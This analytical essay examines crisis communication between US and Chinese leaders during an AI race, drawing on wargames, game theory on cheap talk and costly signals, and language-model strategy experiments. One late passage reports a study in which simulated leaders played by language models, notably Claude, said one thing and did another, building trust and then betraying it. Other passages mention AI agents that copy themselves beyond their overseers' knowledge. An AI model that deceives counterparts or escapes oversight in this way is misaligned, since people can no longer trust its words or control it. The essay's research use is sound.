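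The president would learn little from the answer by itself. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is responsible. The Chinese leader would probably deny it whether he was guilty or innocent, so his denial would leave the estimate at 50 per cent. The president could instead ask him to disconnect a Chinese data centre from which the agents are spreading. If her advisers think an innocent government would do this 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent of the time, seeing him do it should reduce their estimate of Chinese guilt from 50 to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why it is better to ask for something the American side can observe.

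Asking is also risky because it shows Beijing that Washington does not know who attacked it and may be struggling to respond. Players in Robot Insurgency were very concerned that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for options to deter this. A leader with the same concern might prefer to say nothing until she had answers. Or she could tell Xi in one message both that she is not blaming China for the attack and that American forces around Taiwan remain ready.

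Waiting also has consequences, however. Players in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive, even disruptive, responses. But in another set of mock Principals Committee games, about cyberattacks, players responded more slowly and tentatively the less certain they were that a government was behind an attack (report republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action".

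A committee in a real AI crisis would probably face both kinds of uncertainty. It would hesitate to accuse China without proof, but it would also feel pressure to act before the next attack. An early call suits that position fairly well because it commits the president to much less than a mobilisation or a joint operation. The players described a hard choice between confronting China and collaborating deeply with it, but a short conversation would not have required either.

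### Human experts in a crisis near Taiwan

In a wargame built by Max Lamparth and his colleagues at Stanford, teams choose from a single list of options that includes both diplomacy and force. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used the game mainly to compare human experts with language models, but the human teams are also of interest on their own. The second version of the paper covers 21 human teams, with a total of 107 participants from universities, intelligence, the armed forces and government.

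The game is set in 2026. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team plays National Security Council officials, who advise the president. He has given them three priorities, in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. A call to Beijing would most directly serve the third.

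In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly vary how accurate the weapon is and how well the crew knows how to use it. In the second move, every team learns that the president used the weapon, that it did not perform as intended, and that it killed members of the Chinese militia. The teams then plan a response to China, and the researchers randomly vary whether China is trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

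This exercise is one of the few in which an American president would need to explain an accident with an AI system to the government whose people it killed. The president could tell Xi that the weapon had malfunctioned and that the fleet had switched it off. Chinese commanders could then see whether the ships kept firing. Players cannot have this conversation in the game because the researchers fixed China's behaviour in advance.

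Across the two moves, the researchers recorded which of 21 possible actions each team chose. The actions ranged from diplomacy and economic sanctions through cyberattacks and special forces to conventional strikes and an invasion. A team could pick several, so no team had to choose between talking and fighting.

For the same reason, a count of the teams that chose diplomacy would reveal little about restraint. If 14 of the 21 teams had chosen diplomacy and 14 had chosen some use of force, anywhere from none to seven could have chosen diplomacy without force, and finding the exact number would require a count of the teams that chose both. The paper's main comparison shows how much more or less often the language models chose each action than the human teams did. It does not give the share of human teams that chose diplomacy or the share that combined it with force.

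China's randomly assigned posture affected the human players' choices. Crew training and weapon accuracy were also assigned at random, but training had no detectable effect, and any effect of accuracy was too weak to confirm with so few teams. The experts adjusted their advice to what they learned about the rival rather than simply carrying out a plan made in advance. A reassuring message from Beijing might also have changed their advice, but believing a promise is riskier than believing a briefing from the game's organisers, which players have no reason to doubt.

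### What would make a team call early?

A shared threat is the best-supported reason for seeking contact. In Robot Insurgency, the wish to work with China came up in every exercise once players knew that the AI was attacking everyone. In Two Moonshots, the players interested in an understanding with China were those who emphasised the danger of the technology itself. Another RAND scenario, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, fits this pattern by contrast. Its players faced a Chinese influence campaign that stirred up American anger about AI and led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's summary of the resulting recommendations includes closer work with allies and clear strategies for escalation, but no approach to Beijing.

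These scenarios differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. Robot Insurgency had a common enemy, but it also had a confirmed culprit and a threat that the United States clearly could not handle alone. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues more generally that neither country can manage rogue actors or runaway AI agents alone, so both have reasons to talk. But this is an argument by RAND analysts, and RAND also wrote the scenarios, so it should not count as independent confirmation of what the players thought.

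A shared threat may also encourage contact only once it is obvious. Players in Robot Insurgency learned a week into the crisis that they had a common enemy, by which time the agents had spread around the world. If advisers wait for that kind of certainty, they will call the other side too late to contain much of the threat.

The effect of uncertain attribution is harder to predict. A team that does not know who attacked has more reason to make contact, because it has something to ask and retaliation is riskier. But it also cannot tell whether it would be consulting a fellow victim or giving the attacker useful information. The players' demand for faster attribution suggests that many of them would rather know who was responsible before speaking to Beijing.

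The case for a known counterpart rests on what players said they lacked, since none of these exercises gave some teams such a contact and withheld it from others. An American official who has spoken to the same person in Beijing every month knows whom to call and roughly how he talks when nothing is wrong. The president's advisers could suggest a call through that official in the first hour, without having to decide who should make it or what it would imply. But familiarity can also make people too trusting, as the American team in the online game found when the friendly Chinese player was secretly preparing to overtake them.

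A one-sided exercise could distinguish between these explanations quite cheaply. Every team would face the same cyberattack and receive the same staff papers, none of which would mention a call. Half the teams would learn that China had suffered the same attack. Within each half, some teams would have a named official in Beijing whom they already knew, and the others would not. The notetaker would record when somebody first suggested contacting China, for what purpose, and whether the committee included the suggestion in its advice.

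Ten sessions of each version would make forty in all, which is feasible, since RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* alone draws on 26. Analysts could also use the notes from games RAND has already run to count how often a player suggested a call and how often the rest of the committee took up the idea.

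## Why is a message from a rival leader disbelieved or read as stalling?

In the invented crisis, the Chinese leader's laboratory is about six weeks from finishing its system. If the president takes advice to call him and he answers, he may tell her, as she hopes, that he does not want a war, that he will stop the work, and that their officials should meet next week to settle the details. A leader who meant to stop would say this, but so would one who needed six undisturbed weeks to finish. The second leader would be stalling, which means using talks to gain time while one's own position improves.

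### Why words alone reveal so little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who know how much damage war does don't just ask each other what they would fight over. In his model, one state decides how much of a disputed prize to seize, and the other can first announce what it would go to war to keep. The announcement is cheap talk, meaning that the state gives up nothing by making it. If the first state took less whenever it heard a firm announcement, the second would always make one, whether or not it was willing to fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have without it.

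The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If a promise to stop were always enough to make the president call off sabotage, the Chinese leader would make that promise whatever he was planning.

Fearon finds both disbelief and insincere talks in the July 1914 crisis. German leaders gave little weight to Russian warnings about Serbia because they knew that Russia would want to sound firm in any case. The German chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor.

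A message can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver needs to know before acting. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

For example, suppose the president thinks the Chinese system could be anywhere from 0 to 12 months from completion, with every date equally likely. The Chinese leader always wants her to think it is one month further off than it really is, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between her estimate and the one that side wants her to have. If she accepted exact figures, he would add a month to each, so she can't rely on them. But he can credibly tell her whether completion is less or more than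 four months away, and she would then estimate two months or eight. If the truth is three months, he would like her to think four. An estimate of two is closer to four than an estimate of eight is, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her estimate to be at least three months too late, she could not believe anything he told her about the date.

### Signals that a staller would avoid

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that "Talk can be cheap when moves are not". A move can harm the sender, expose it to risk, or limit its later choices, so it provides evidence that speech does not. Schelling also saw that some honest people cannot prove what they say, such as a prisoner tortured for secrets he does not know. A Chinese leader whose system really was a harmless research tool might also be unable to prove it.

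Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew a related distinction in 1970 between signals and indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes signals as statements of intent made "on the cheap", and indices as behaviour too costly, or too much a part of the actor's basic make-up, to fake. Researchers now usually call the first cheap talk and the second costly signals.

Fearon explains that an informative signal must involve a sacrifice that a less resolved state might not want to make. A reassurance should therefore be something that a sincere leader would do but a staller would be reluctant to do. A state visit takes money and effort, but a staller would gladly provide both in exchange for six more weeks, so the visit does not show sincerity. Halting a training run, the long computation that produces an AI system, would take away the time the staller was trying to gain.

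Fearon also warns that costly signals of firmness, such as mobilising troops, can make war more likely. These signals are convincing partly because they are dangerous. A halt does not create that danger, but the other side may use the pause to catch up, so even a sincere leader may hesitate to halt first.

### A call and a halt in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the president thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the Chinese leader sincerely wants to stop and a 60 per cent chance that he is stalling. She expects a sincere leader to call with probability 0.9 and a staller with probability 0.8, since a staller loses nothing by calling. She expects a sincere leader to halt the training run visibly with probability 0.8 and a staller with probability 0.1. In 1,000 such crises, 360 sincere leaders and 480 stallers would call, so a call raises her estimate that he is sincere only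 from 40 to 43 per cent. A visible halt would come from 320 sincere leaders and 60 stallers, so it would raise her estimate from 40 to 84 per cent.

| What the president sees | Sincere leaders | Stallers | Chance that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call, before she could expect to see a halt | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| A call and a halt | 288 | 48 | 86% |
| A call but no halt | 72 | 432 | 14% |
| A halt but no call | 32 | 12 | 73% |

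The call alone raises her estimate by only about three percentage points. If she then waits long enough that she should have seen a halt, and sees none, her estimate falls to 14 per cent, well below where it started. This is a problem for a sincere leader who promises to stop but cannot make the halt visible.

Whether she should wait or go ahead with sabotage also depends on the stakes. Suppose that waiting does twice as much harm if he is stalling as it does good if he is sincere. If p is the chance that he is sincere, waiting is better on average when p is greater than 2(1 − p), or above 67 per cent. The call leaves her estimate far below that threshold, but the call and halt together raise it above. A call alone would change her decision only if her estimate had started between 64 and 67 per cent.

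The calculation assumes that a leader of a given type is equally likely to halt the run whether or not he calls. But a careful staller might plan the call and a fake halt together, perhaps by switching off one data centre and continuing in another. If 30 per cent of the stallers who call also stage a halt, seeing both the call and the halt raises her estimate only to 67 per cent, where waiting and sabotage are equally good.

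The Chinese leader could also ask for two days instead of six weeks, which would make waiting less risky because a staller gains much less in two days. If waiting wrongly now does only half as much harm as waiting rightly prevents, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, and the president should wait even on her original estimate. But the two sides have to use the time, for example to arrange a way for her to see the halt. Otherwise she faces the same choice two days later with less time left.

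Schelling drew a similar lesson from the Greek writer Xenophon, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026). A Greek army was leaving Persia under escort by a Persian army, and each feared an attack. The Greek commander met his Persian counterpart to end the suspicion through personal contact, and the Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling thought the Greeks were wrong to assume that they could remove the danger of distrust only by replacing it with trust. Similarly, the president can accept a two-day pause even if the Chinese leader is lying.

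### Why an AI race makes the rival harder to believe

Much of the progress in an AI race is hidden. Satellites can photograph a missile silo under construction, but a data centre may look the same from above whether its computers are training a new system or running an old one. Part of a country's lead may also come from a better algorithm, which would not show up in a satellite photo. This makes it easier for a leader who is stalling to fake a halt, so a sincere leader has more trouble proving that theirs is real.

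A proposal from either side can also look like stalling, because delay could help the side that makes it. In the invented crisis, three weeks of talks would take the Chinese laboratory halfway to completion, so Washington has reason to suspect an offer to talk while the work continues. Beijing would have equal reason to suspect an American request for a pause, since the American laboratories are behind and might secretly keep working to catch up.

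A leader may be wrong about his own country. A laboratory may ignore his order to halt, or an AI system may have copied itself to computers that his officials don't know about. The US president therefore has to judge whether the Chinese leader is honest, knows the facts and can enforce his orders. The Chinese leader has the same difficulty with the US president's promises, as the team playing China found in the online game of Intelligence Rising when Alphabet broke the treaty.

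The recipient's existing beliefs matter more when the evidence is this unclear. An adviser who starts out 10 per cent confident in the Chinese leader, and otherwise accepts the president's figures, would be only 50 per cent confident after seeing both the call and the halt. Even if both reasoned perfectly, the president would want to wait and the adviser would still favour sabotage.

In a 1968 article, Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. A suspicious adviser might therefore see the halt as routine maintenance rather than a signal. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argues that personal biases and organisational interests also influence which indicators observers find credible. She expects political leaders and intelligence agencies to trust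 different indicators. For instance, the president might be impressed by how frank the Chinese leader sounded on the phone, while her analysts might want to know how much electricity his data centres were using.

### When the president believes him and still wants to attack

Even perfect honesty may not prevent a conflict, because of what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal to war but be unable to make it last, because one of them will later gain from breaking it.

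Suppose that everything the United States and China are competing for is worth 100 points. If they fight now, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning it all and loses 20 points to the war itself, so each can expect 30. Both would do better with an equal division, which gives each of them 50. But once China finishes its AI system, the United States would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war and could expect to lose 10 points by fighting. It would then accept almost any terms, and China would have every reason to demand all 100 points. An American president who foresees this may choose to fight now for an expected 30 points rather than accept a promise of 50 that China will soon have no reason to keep.

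Neither side in this example is lying or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, not because it expects an invasion later.

In his general version, the issues in dispute are worth 1 in each period. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and then stays there. War costs the declining state c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with the present one. The declining state attacks if

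δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. The losses from war therefore deter a state less when it cares about the distant future, because it would suffer them once but live with its weaker position in every later period. If leaders thought that an AI lead would be permanent, they would have more reason to attack early.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations for war, hidden information and commitment problems, to the race for superintelligence. It gives more weight to commitment problems, which matters for hotlines because they carry information. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that most formal research on war had focused too much on information, which often explains prolonged conflicts poorly.

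*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. A promise to refrain would not help, because sabotage is the best response even to an honest rival. Allowing preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes growing risks to both sides, such as misuse of the technology or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, and we do not know whether real leaders would value the outcomes the same way.

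A visible halt does not fully solve the commitment problem either. It may convince the president that his rival means to stop today, but the Chinese leader could change his mind next month and restart the training run within hours. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that nations have sometimes made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came, and they can do the same with promises. Fearon suggests that a rising state may do better to transfer or limit the source of its new strength. In an AI race, China might give American laboratories access to the finished system, or let inspectors remove some of the chips needed to build it. The leaders could still use the call to arrange such a deal, but the protection for the United States would come from the shared access or the removed chips.

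### When a call can be enough

Cheap talk is much more useful when both leaders want the same outcome but are unsure of each other. Game theorists call the situation a stag hunt if each leader would attack only when expecting the other to attack. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Fearon thinks communication should easily solve this problem, and doubts that two states would go to war if coordination were their only problem. A leader who prefers peace as long as the other side stays peaceful has no reason to falsely reassure it.

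Game theory partly supports this. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, shows that if sender and receiver have identical interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything he knows. If their interests are completely opposed, talk is no more informative than babbling. But even with identical interests, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose his words carefully. A president who is used to treating calls from Beijing as propaganda may dismiss a true message.

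Schelling imagines a Soviet nuclear weapon exploding by accident on a Soviet base. Moscow could help both sides by quickly telling Washington that it knew the cause and did not regard the explosion as the start of an American attack. An AI equivalent might be a Chinese power failure that Beijing first blames on American hackers and then traces to its own software. A call saying so would be believable because Beijing would gain little by inventing the story.

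Schelling thought that most false alarms would require more than this. If American officials feared that Soviet bombers were on their way, Moscow would have to prove where the bombers were. Ordinary arms inspections look for signs of cheating over months or years, but in a crisis each side needs positive evidence of what the other is doing. An honest government has a strong reason to provide it. Schelling imagined aircraft deliberately flying where the other side's radar could see them. He also recommended building more inspection capacity than an agreement needs in normal times, because nobody can set it up in the few hours of a crisis. For an AI halt, this might mean having inspectors who already know the data centre and can watch its operators shut down the computers.

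Private messages can also be informative when the two sides have real conflicts of interest. Economists whom Fearon cites showed that cheap talk can credibly indicate a willingness to negotiate seriously. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat may damage two states' whole relationship, beyond the issue in dispute. A less determined state may not want to risk that, so a threat can reveal resolve even though it is only words. But this works better for a warning than for a reassurance. If the president threatens sabotage, the Chinese leader may start preparing for a wider conflict, which would hurt him if he were bluffing. If he falsely tells her that he is stopping, he loses little until she discovers the lie.

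One way to tell these crises apart is to ask whether either leader would still want to attack if each knew everything the other knew. If neither would, the crisis is a misunderstanding, and a believable message can end it. If one would, the cause is a real shift in power, and ending the crisis requires changing what the weaker side can expect after the talks. RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, in which China suddenly gains an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, involves both a misunderstanding and a shift in power. A call could help establish whether Beijing had ordered the attacks on American banks, but it would not restore US access to Chinese networks.

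### When machines contradict the leader

Suppose the Chinese leader says his forces are standing down, and twenty minutes later a Chinese underwater drone attacks an American ship. If the drone was following an old order or had misread the ship's manoeuvres, the attack was not evidence of the leader's intentions. But a president who followed the usual advice to trust moves over words would assume that the leader chose the attack and conclude that he had lied.

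How far her trust should fall depends on how often she thinks drones malfunction. After the call, she put the chance that he was sincere at 43 per cent. If she thinks an attack like this has a 5 per cent chance of happening under a sincere leader and a 50 per cent chance under a staller, her estimate drops to 7 per cent. If she knows that drones often malfunction and raises the figure for a sincere leader to 30 per cent, her estimate drops only to 31 per cent. But if malfunctions are common, a staller can also order an attack and blame the machine.

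*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study, used a wargame about conventional conflict rather than a race to build advanced AI. It reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because a rival may not be able to see a software setting, and a leader who gives his machines more freedom may find it harder to keep a later promise to hold back.

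The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly attempts to calm a conflict. For example, if one leader orders ships to slow down as a conciliatory gesture, the other side's software may treat them as easier targets. They also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that a government risks more by sending sailors than by sending a drone, which makes the signal more credible. These findings are exploratory, and a single wargame cannot establish how often such escalation would happen.

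In a more recent exercise about a South China Sea crisis, described by Breaking Defense, the United States and China both deployed large numbers of aerial drones, uncrewed ships and small submarines. Some ran on AI and others by remote control, which sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link is working. A leader in such a crisis could pass on a false account of an incident in good faith because his own officers had not seen what happened. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, discusses the danger that defence planners may rely on AI recommendations they cannot inspect. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) acknowledges that the causes of escalation by AI players in wargames are still unclear.

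An explanation over the hotline would be more convincing if the Chinese leader also recalled the other drones where American sensors could detect the withdrawal. A leader who was stalling so that he could keep attacking would be reluctant to do that. But if the Chinese navy has lost contact with its drones, even a sincere leader cannot recall them, and the president may have only the leader's word that he tried.

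## Does adding a communication channel reduce conflict in language-model simulations?

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared games in which the language models playing both sides could talk to each other with games in which they could not. None of the exercises with human players described so far made this comparison.

In each period of Chupilkin's game, two agents independently choose to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either attacks, or after ten periods if neither does, but the agents don't know this limit. Each agent's best outcome is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each agent has a reason to attack even though both would prefer peace to war.

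In one version of the game, each agent could also post a message every period to a log both could read. The messages were not binding, so an agent could promise restraint and attack anyway. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. War broke out in 52 of the 80 games without messages (65 per cent) and in 34 of the 80 games with them (42.5 per cent).

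Chupilkin also reports these percentages with each model left out in turn, which is enough to work out the number of wars for each one:

| Model | Wars in 20 games without messages | Wars in 20 games with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for 17 of the 18 fewer wars when models could send messages. GPT-5 attacked almost as often with messages as without them, and Sonnet had no wars even without them. Chupilkin describes the effect as pointing the same way across models, which is fair in that no model fought more when it could communicate. But the average greatly overstates how much messages reduced GPT-5's attacks.

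Most of the wars that still occurred with messaging were one-sided. Both agents attacked at once in 27 of the 52 wars without messages, but in only 7 of the 34 wars with them. Chupilkin concludes that messaging is especially good at reducing mutual first strikes, but a general decline in attacks could produce much the same pattern. The agents made 79 attacks in the games without messages and 41 in the games with them, about half as many. If each agent becomes half as likely to attack and the two decide independently, both will attack at once only a quarter as often, and a quarter of 27 is about 7.

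The number of one-sided wars rose slightly with the channel, from 25 to 27, so it didn't reduce the number of agents that held back and were attacked. Holding back did become somewhat safer, because more agents did it. The other side attacked 23 per cent of the agents that never attacked, down from 31 per cent without messages, but that is still a high risk for a leader whose country is at stake.

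### The wars began before anyone could read a message

Agents could read each other's messages only in the period after they were sent, but 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first period, as did 51 of the 52 wars in games without them. The whole difference of 18 wars therefore arose in the first period, before either agent had read a message from the other.

After the first period, messages had almost no wars left to prevent. Of the games still peaceful at that point, one of the 29 without messages later ended in war, as did one of the 47 with messages.

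One possible explanation is that the prospect of talking made it worth the risk of not attacking at the start. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and p is the chance that the other agent attacks now. Attacking is worth 3 − 2p on average. If the game ends after this period, doing nothing is worth only 2 − 2p, so attacking is always better. But if an agent expects peace now to lead to one more peaceful period, worth another 2 points, doing nothing is worth 4 − 4p, which is better than attacking when p is below one half. If it expects two more peaceful periods, doing nothing is worth 6 − 6p, which is better when p is below three quarters. An agent that expects messages to help keep the peace later can therefore accept a higher risk of being attacked now.

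These point values are invented, since Chupilkin gave the models only the ranking. The basic prompt did not specify whether the rewards of peace would add up over time, and the models' responses differed on this. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that it ruled out the worst outcome, while Sonnet's response described attacking as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes". A channel is of little use to a model that reasons as GPT-5 did here, because such a model gives little weight to the future that the channel might improve.

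The experiment does not distinguish the prospect of talking from two other possible explanations. Mentioning messages may have made the game seem friendlier, as calling a negotiation a "partnership" might. Or an agent writing a peaceful message to the other may have chosen an action to match it.

Chupilkin attributes most of the effect to signalling and reciprocity, and argues that messages helped the agents build "a cooperative script". He reports that the wars began early and that messages did not delay them, but he does not test whether the prospect of messages would have been enough without their content.

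His evidence for reciprocity comes from what the agents wrote. Entries about trust or signalling made up 14 per cent of their private reasoning when they could exchange messages and 5 per cent when they could not. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side should attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", which would have removed the danger of a surprise attack. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly promised to do nothing and asked whether the other agent would do the same.

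These records overrepresent peaceful games. A game that lasts ten periods can produce 20 public messages, while one that ends in the first period produces two. When Sonnet wrote of "eight periods of outstanding cooperation", the peace already existed. Longer games also add more private reasoning about trust, so the rise in such entries may partly be a result of the peace rather than its cause.

In another GPT-5 game, one agent proposed cooperation and the other posted "I'm attacking now." The warning was honest, but it came in the same turn as the attack, too late for the other side to use it.

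Researchers could test the explanations at little expense by adding two versions of the game. In one, the agents would know about the log but always find it empty. In the other, they would exchange a message before the first move. If the games with an empty log were as peaceful as Chupilkin's, his result could be explained without the messages. A similar finding in people would mean that a hotline could do some good just because both leaders knew it was there. If only the early exchange helped, the priority would be to get a message through before anyone acts.

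Another useful test would add messages to the version in which the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. Chupilkin ran that version only without a channel, and all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. The agents often reasoned backward from the last period, when an attack could have no later consequences. An AI race may also have a rough finishing date, such as the six weeks that the Chinese laboratory needs in the invented crisis. Chupilkin's result for messages comes from a game with no known end, where cooperation is easier.

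### What happens when the message comes first

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had two agents exchange messages before each move. Each agent wrote one short sentence without seeing the other's, read the sentence it received, and then chose action A or B. They played ten rounds and were not told when the game would end. The researchers used four small, freely downloadable models, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). These models are much less capable than the leading systems.

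The agents played four games that differed in how far their interests conflicted:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the order of payoffs is the same as in Chupilkin's game, with B as the attack.
- In Snowdrift, each would like to choose B while the other chooses A, but it is worst for both if neither gives way.
- In the Stag Hunt, A is best if the other agent also chooses it, and B is safer if it does not.
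- In Harmony, A is best whatever the other agent does.

Lorè and colleagues presented each game in six settings, including business, friendship and international relations. They ran 100 pairs of agents for every combination of model, game and setting, with and without messages, or 19,200 pairs in total.

The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, agents switched 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations and less steady in five, all involving friends or colleagues. In the international-relations setting, behaviour became steadier in 13 of 16 combinations and less steady in none.

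The agents in these games mostly settled on cooperation, although two agents that attacked each other in every round would also count as perfectly stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents chose A in 42 per cent of rounds without messages and 72 per cent with them, while the share of rounds in which both chose B fell from 25 to 8 per cent. With messages, all four models chose A more often in that game, by between 9 percentage points (Falcon) and 47 (Qwen).

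It is less clear that the agents were reassuring each other. Without messages, Qwen and Granite usually switched between A and B every round, even in Harmony, where an agent has no reason to choose B and fear of the other side therefore cannot explain the switching. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may have tended not to repeat their last answer, but did not test this. Messages reduced switching by 83 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Much of the headline effect may therefore come from reduced switching in two models.

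The comparison between games also gives little support to the usual theory of cheap talk, which predicts that talk will help much more in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With messages, joint cooperation rose by about 27 points in the Stag Hunt and 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents already cooperated more in the Stag Hunt, which left less room to improve, but the results were close even after allowing for this, as messages closed 60 per cent of the gap to full cooperation in the Stag Hunt and 52 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

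The researchers did not set out to test promises. They told the agents not to disclose their actions or strategy in the messages, so an agent that obeyed could write something friendly about mutual benefit but could not say "I will choose A". The Chinese leader's promise to stop a training run would have broken that rule.

### Sentences about the sky

To test whether a message's content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with messages. They kept each game's earlier history the same, changed only the latest message, and measured how likely the model was to choose A or B. From these probabilities, they calculated how often the model would be expected to switch between rounds.

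Some replays replaced the message with unrelated text that began "The sky is blue. Grass is green." This text appeared either as plain text or as a message from the other agent. The results below are reductions in expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points. A negative number means the model switched more.

| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
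| The other agent's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text shown as the other agent's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Falcon, the sentences about the sky worked about as well as the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the real message was no better than silence. Only Qwen became much steadier because of what the other agent had written. Still, all four models responded better to a real message than to nonsense from the same apparent sender, so they were not ignoring the content. But in a simple comparison of games with and without messages, some effects that any extra text could produce would have looked like effects of communication.

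The message's apparent author also mattered. Expected switching fell by 13 points when the researchers showed Qwen its own message as if the other agent had sent it, but by only 4 points when they showed the other agent's message as if Qwen had written it.

The replay effects are much smaller than the differences between whole games, but the two measure different things, because each replay begins from a history that earlier messages had already influenced. Granite's behaviour in full games may depend on messages from previous rounds, or on messages it wrote itself, even if the latest message it received made no difference.

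Lorè and colleagues also paired the other agent's last action, A or B, with a message that it intended either to pursue mutual benefit or to put its own score first. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after an A and lowered it by 24 points after a B. Granite showed a similar reversal. One interpretation is that these models were more likely to switch when the message did not match the recent action, though the researchers avoid labelling any pairing as consistent because the meaning of A and B depends on the game.

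### Comparing what simulated leaders say with what they do

In an early simulation, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run fictional countries and choose from a list of actions that included sending messages. Their paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, reported that the models tended to escalate. Messages were always available, so the simulation could not show whether the countries would have fought more without them. Chupilkin mainly varied whether the channel was available, while Lorè and colleagues made a message part of every turn and tested substitutes for it.

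In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead studied whether simulated leaders do what they say they will. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The 21 games included one for each model against a copy of itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose a real one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement and actual move only on the next turn. The rival therefore got no advance warning from an announcement of the move it described, but could use it to judge the next move.

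Every game had these signals, so Payne's results cannot show whether adding a channel reduces conflict. They are more useful for understanding how the models treated each other's words.

Claude's actions matched its signals 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When the actions differed from the signals, Claude's were more often more aggressive than announced, GPT-5.2's were more often milder, and Gemini's were split about equally between the two.

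Payne describes Claude's pattern as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and betraying it later. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at the lower levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels.

The scoring may exaggerate this contrast. Payne gave every action a number and counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. A formal diplomatic protest scores 3 and a limited border incursion scores 50, so a leader who announced the first and carried out the second would count as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear actions are 75 to 150 points apart, so a one-step difference usually counts as a mismatch. If Payne used the same rule for the breakdown by level, Claude's apparent change in behaviour partly reflects the spacing of the scale.

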